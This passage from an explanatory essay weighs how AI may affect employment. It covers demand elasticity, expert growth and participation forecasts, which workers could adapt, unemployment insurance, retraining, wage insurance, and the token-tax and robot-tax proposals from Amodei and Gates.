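Narayanan and Kapoor's fifth premise needs enough demand for what people produce with AI. Economists call the favourable case the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that total use of the input rises. Suppose AI makes each worker *m* times as productive, the price falls in proportion, and a 1% fall in price raises demand by about *e*%. Employment then changes by a factor of

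*m*^(*e* − 1).

If productivity doubles and *e* is 1.5, employment rises by 41%. If *e* is 0.5, it falls by 29%. Amodei has described people doing the remaining 10% of a job ten times over. That would keep everyone employed only if customers wanted ten times as much of the product, which is plausible for software but much less plausible for tax returns.

Optimists often cite bank tellers, whose numbers held up after cash machines arrived because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the number of teller jobs fell by two-thirds after mobile banking let customers avoid the branch. AI resembles the cash machine when it helps an accountant and mobile banking when it lets clients do without one.

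### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave their overall expectations, then what they would expect under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, in scenarios much like LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The table shows median forecasts of annual economic growth in the five years to each date.

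| Group | Overall, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | If rapid, 2030 | If rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If it happens, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. AI would cause about half of the fall in participation, equivalent to around ten million lost jobs.

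Amodei's lower figure also implies about ten million more people without work, but by 2030. Spread over 24 years, ten million is about 35,000 a month, which retirement and changes in what students choose to study could absorb. Over the three and a half years left in Amodei's forecast, the losses would come about seven times as fast. Economists and Amodei may therefore disagree more about the speed of the losses than about their eventual scale, and speed matters more to the offices that handle benefit claims.

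The survey's most useful result comes from separating capabilities from adoption. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about when such AI would arrive. Proof that superhuman AI is coming in 2027 would therefore leave most of the argument about jobs unsettled. Economists who imagined rapid progress were also unsure, typically giving a range of 1% to 7% for economic growth around 2050.

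The team contacted 4,866 experts but kept only 121, and the survey closed before the summer's break-ins and METR's report on Anthropic. Those events should affect the 14% figure more than the conditional forecasts, which already assume rapid progress.

72% of the economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% supported a job guarantee. The public favoured both retraining and the broader measures. Gates expects AI to outperform people at such a wide range of work that retraining won't be enough, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026).

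### Who could adapt

A job's exposure to AI doesn't measure how badly a worker would fare after losing it. A Brookings review cites Manning and Aguirre (2026), who combine exposure with savings, age, transferable skills and the number of jobs nearby to study which workers are more likely to adapt. Most Americans in highly exposed jobs are fairly well placed to adapt, since those jobs tend to pay well and cluster in cities. But about six million are highly exposed and have little capacity to adapt, and most of them are women in clerical and administrative work.

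A measure like this works best if jobs disappear one occupation at a time. A paralegal could normally switch to processing insurance claims, but AI may be taking over that job too. *Helping People Choose Careers* finds that occupations with above-average pay and below-average exposure to AI are mostly physical. Few 50-year-old office workers can become electricians quickly, and robots may eventually take over some of those physical jobs as well.

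### Benefits, retraining and money

Unemployment insurance is the main American safeguard for people who lose their jobs, but it is poorly suited to the problems the evidence shows so far. In most states it pays part of a worker's former wage for up to 26 weeks. Applicants need a record of recent earnings, so a graduate who hasn't found a first job usually can't claim it.

Unemployment last exceeded 10% in the spring of 2020, when it reached 14.8%. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits within weeks, but old state computer systems left many people waiting months for the money, and the government's auditors later estimated fraud at $100 billion or more. A state could check its readiness by testing whether its system can pay three times the present number of claimants within three weeks.

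Savings would cover part of the delay. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, 55% of adults said they had set aside enough for three months' expenses. Such savings would help in a recession, when most people eventually return to similar work, but not if their occupation disappears.

Retraining has the most support among economists, but its record is mixed. In a federal experiment that began in 2011, local job centres offered randomly chosen applicants different levels of help. Individual help from staff raised earnings over the next 30 months, but access to funded training did not. Training might raise earnings later, but people also have to choose a skill that AI won't have by then.

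Wage insurance has better results. It replaces part of the lost wages when people take a lower-paid job, which gives them a reason to return to work sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied the version in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers displaced by imports, by comparing people just above and below its age cutoff of 50. According to Karger and colleagues, the insurance shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. Amodei has called for wage insurance too. Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022. Wage insurance would work less well if there were few jobs of any kind to accept.

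Money is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, at least at the lower end of Amodei's range. Paying ten million additional unemployed people $20,000 each a year would cost $200 billion, about 4% of what the federal government collects. His proposed "token tax" would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. That revenue would have to reach $6.7 trillion a year for the tax to raise $200 billion. In the early years of a shock, most of the money would have to come from ordinary taxes and borrowing, while lost wages reduced payroll tax revenue.

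Gates wants to tax AI and robots partly to pay for retraining and partly to slow the replacement of people. He points out that employers pay payroll tax on a worker but can usually deduct the full cost of a robot immediately. Employers also deduct wages, so the robot's tax advantage comes mainly from the employer's 7.65% payroll tax. In his example, a robot costing $10 an hour replaces a worker paid $20, who costs $21.53 with the tax. Even if both were taxed equally, the robot would cost about half as much as the worker. To save that job through taxation alone, a government would have to tax the robot at about 115%.

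He therefore proposes a limit that doesn't depend on price. Society would keep some jobs as "Human Reserved" even when machines could do them, as it keeps land for nature reserves. He told GeekWire that he had explored ways to raise the reserved share of work to 40% and to spread that work among more people through shorter days and earlier retirement. He has not settled who would choose the jobs or how inspectors would stop companies from using robots in them.
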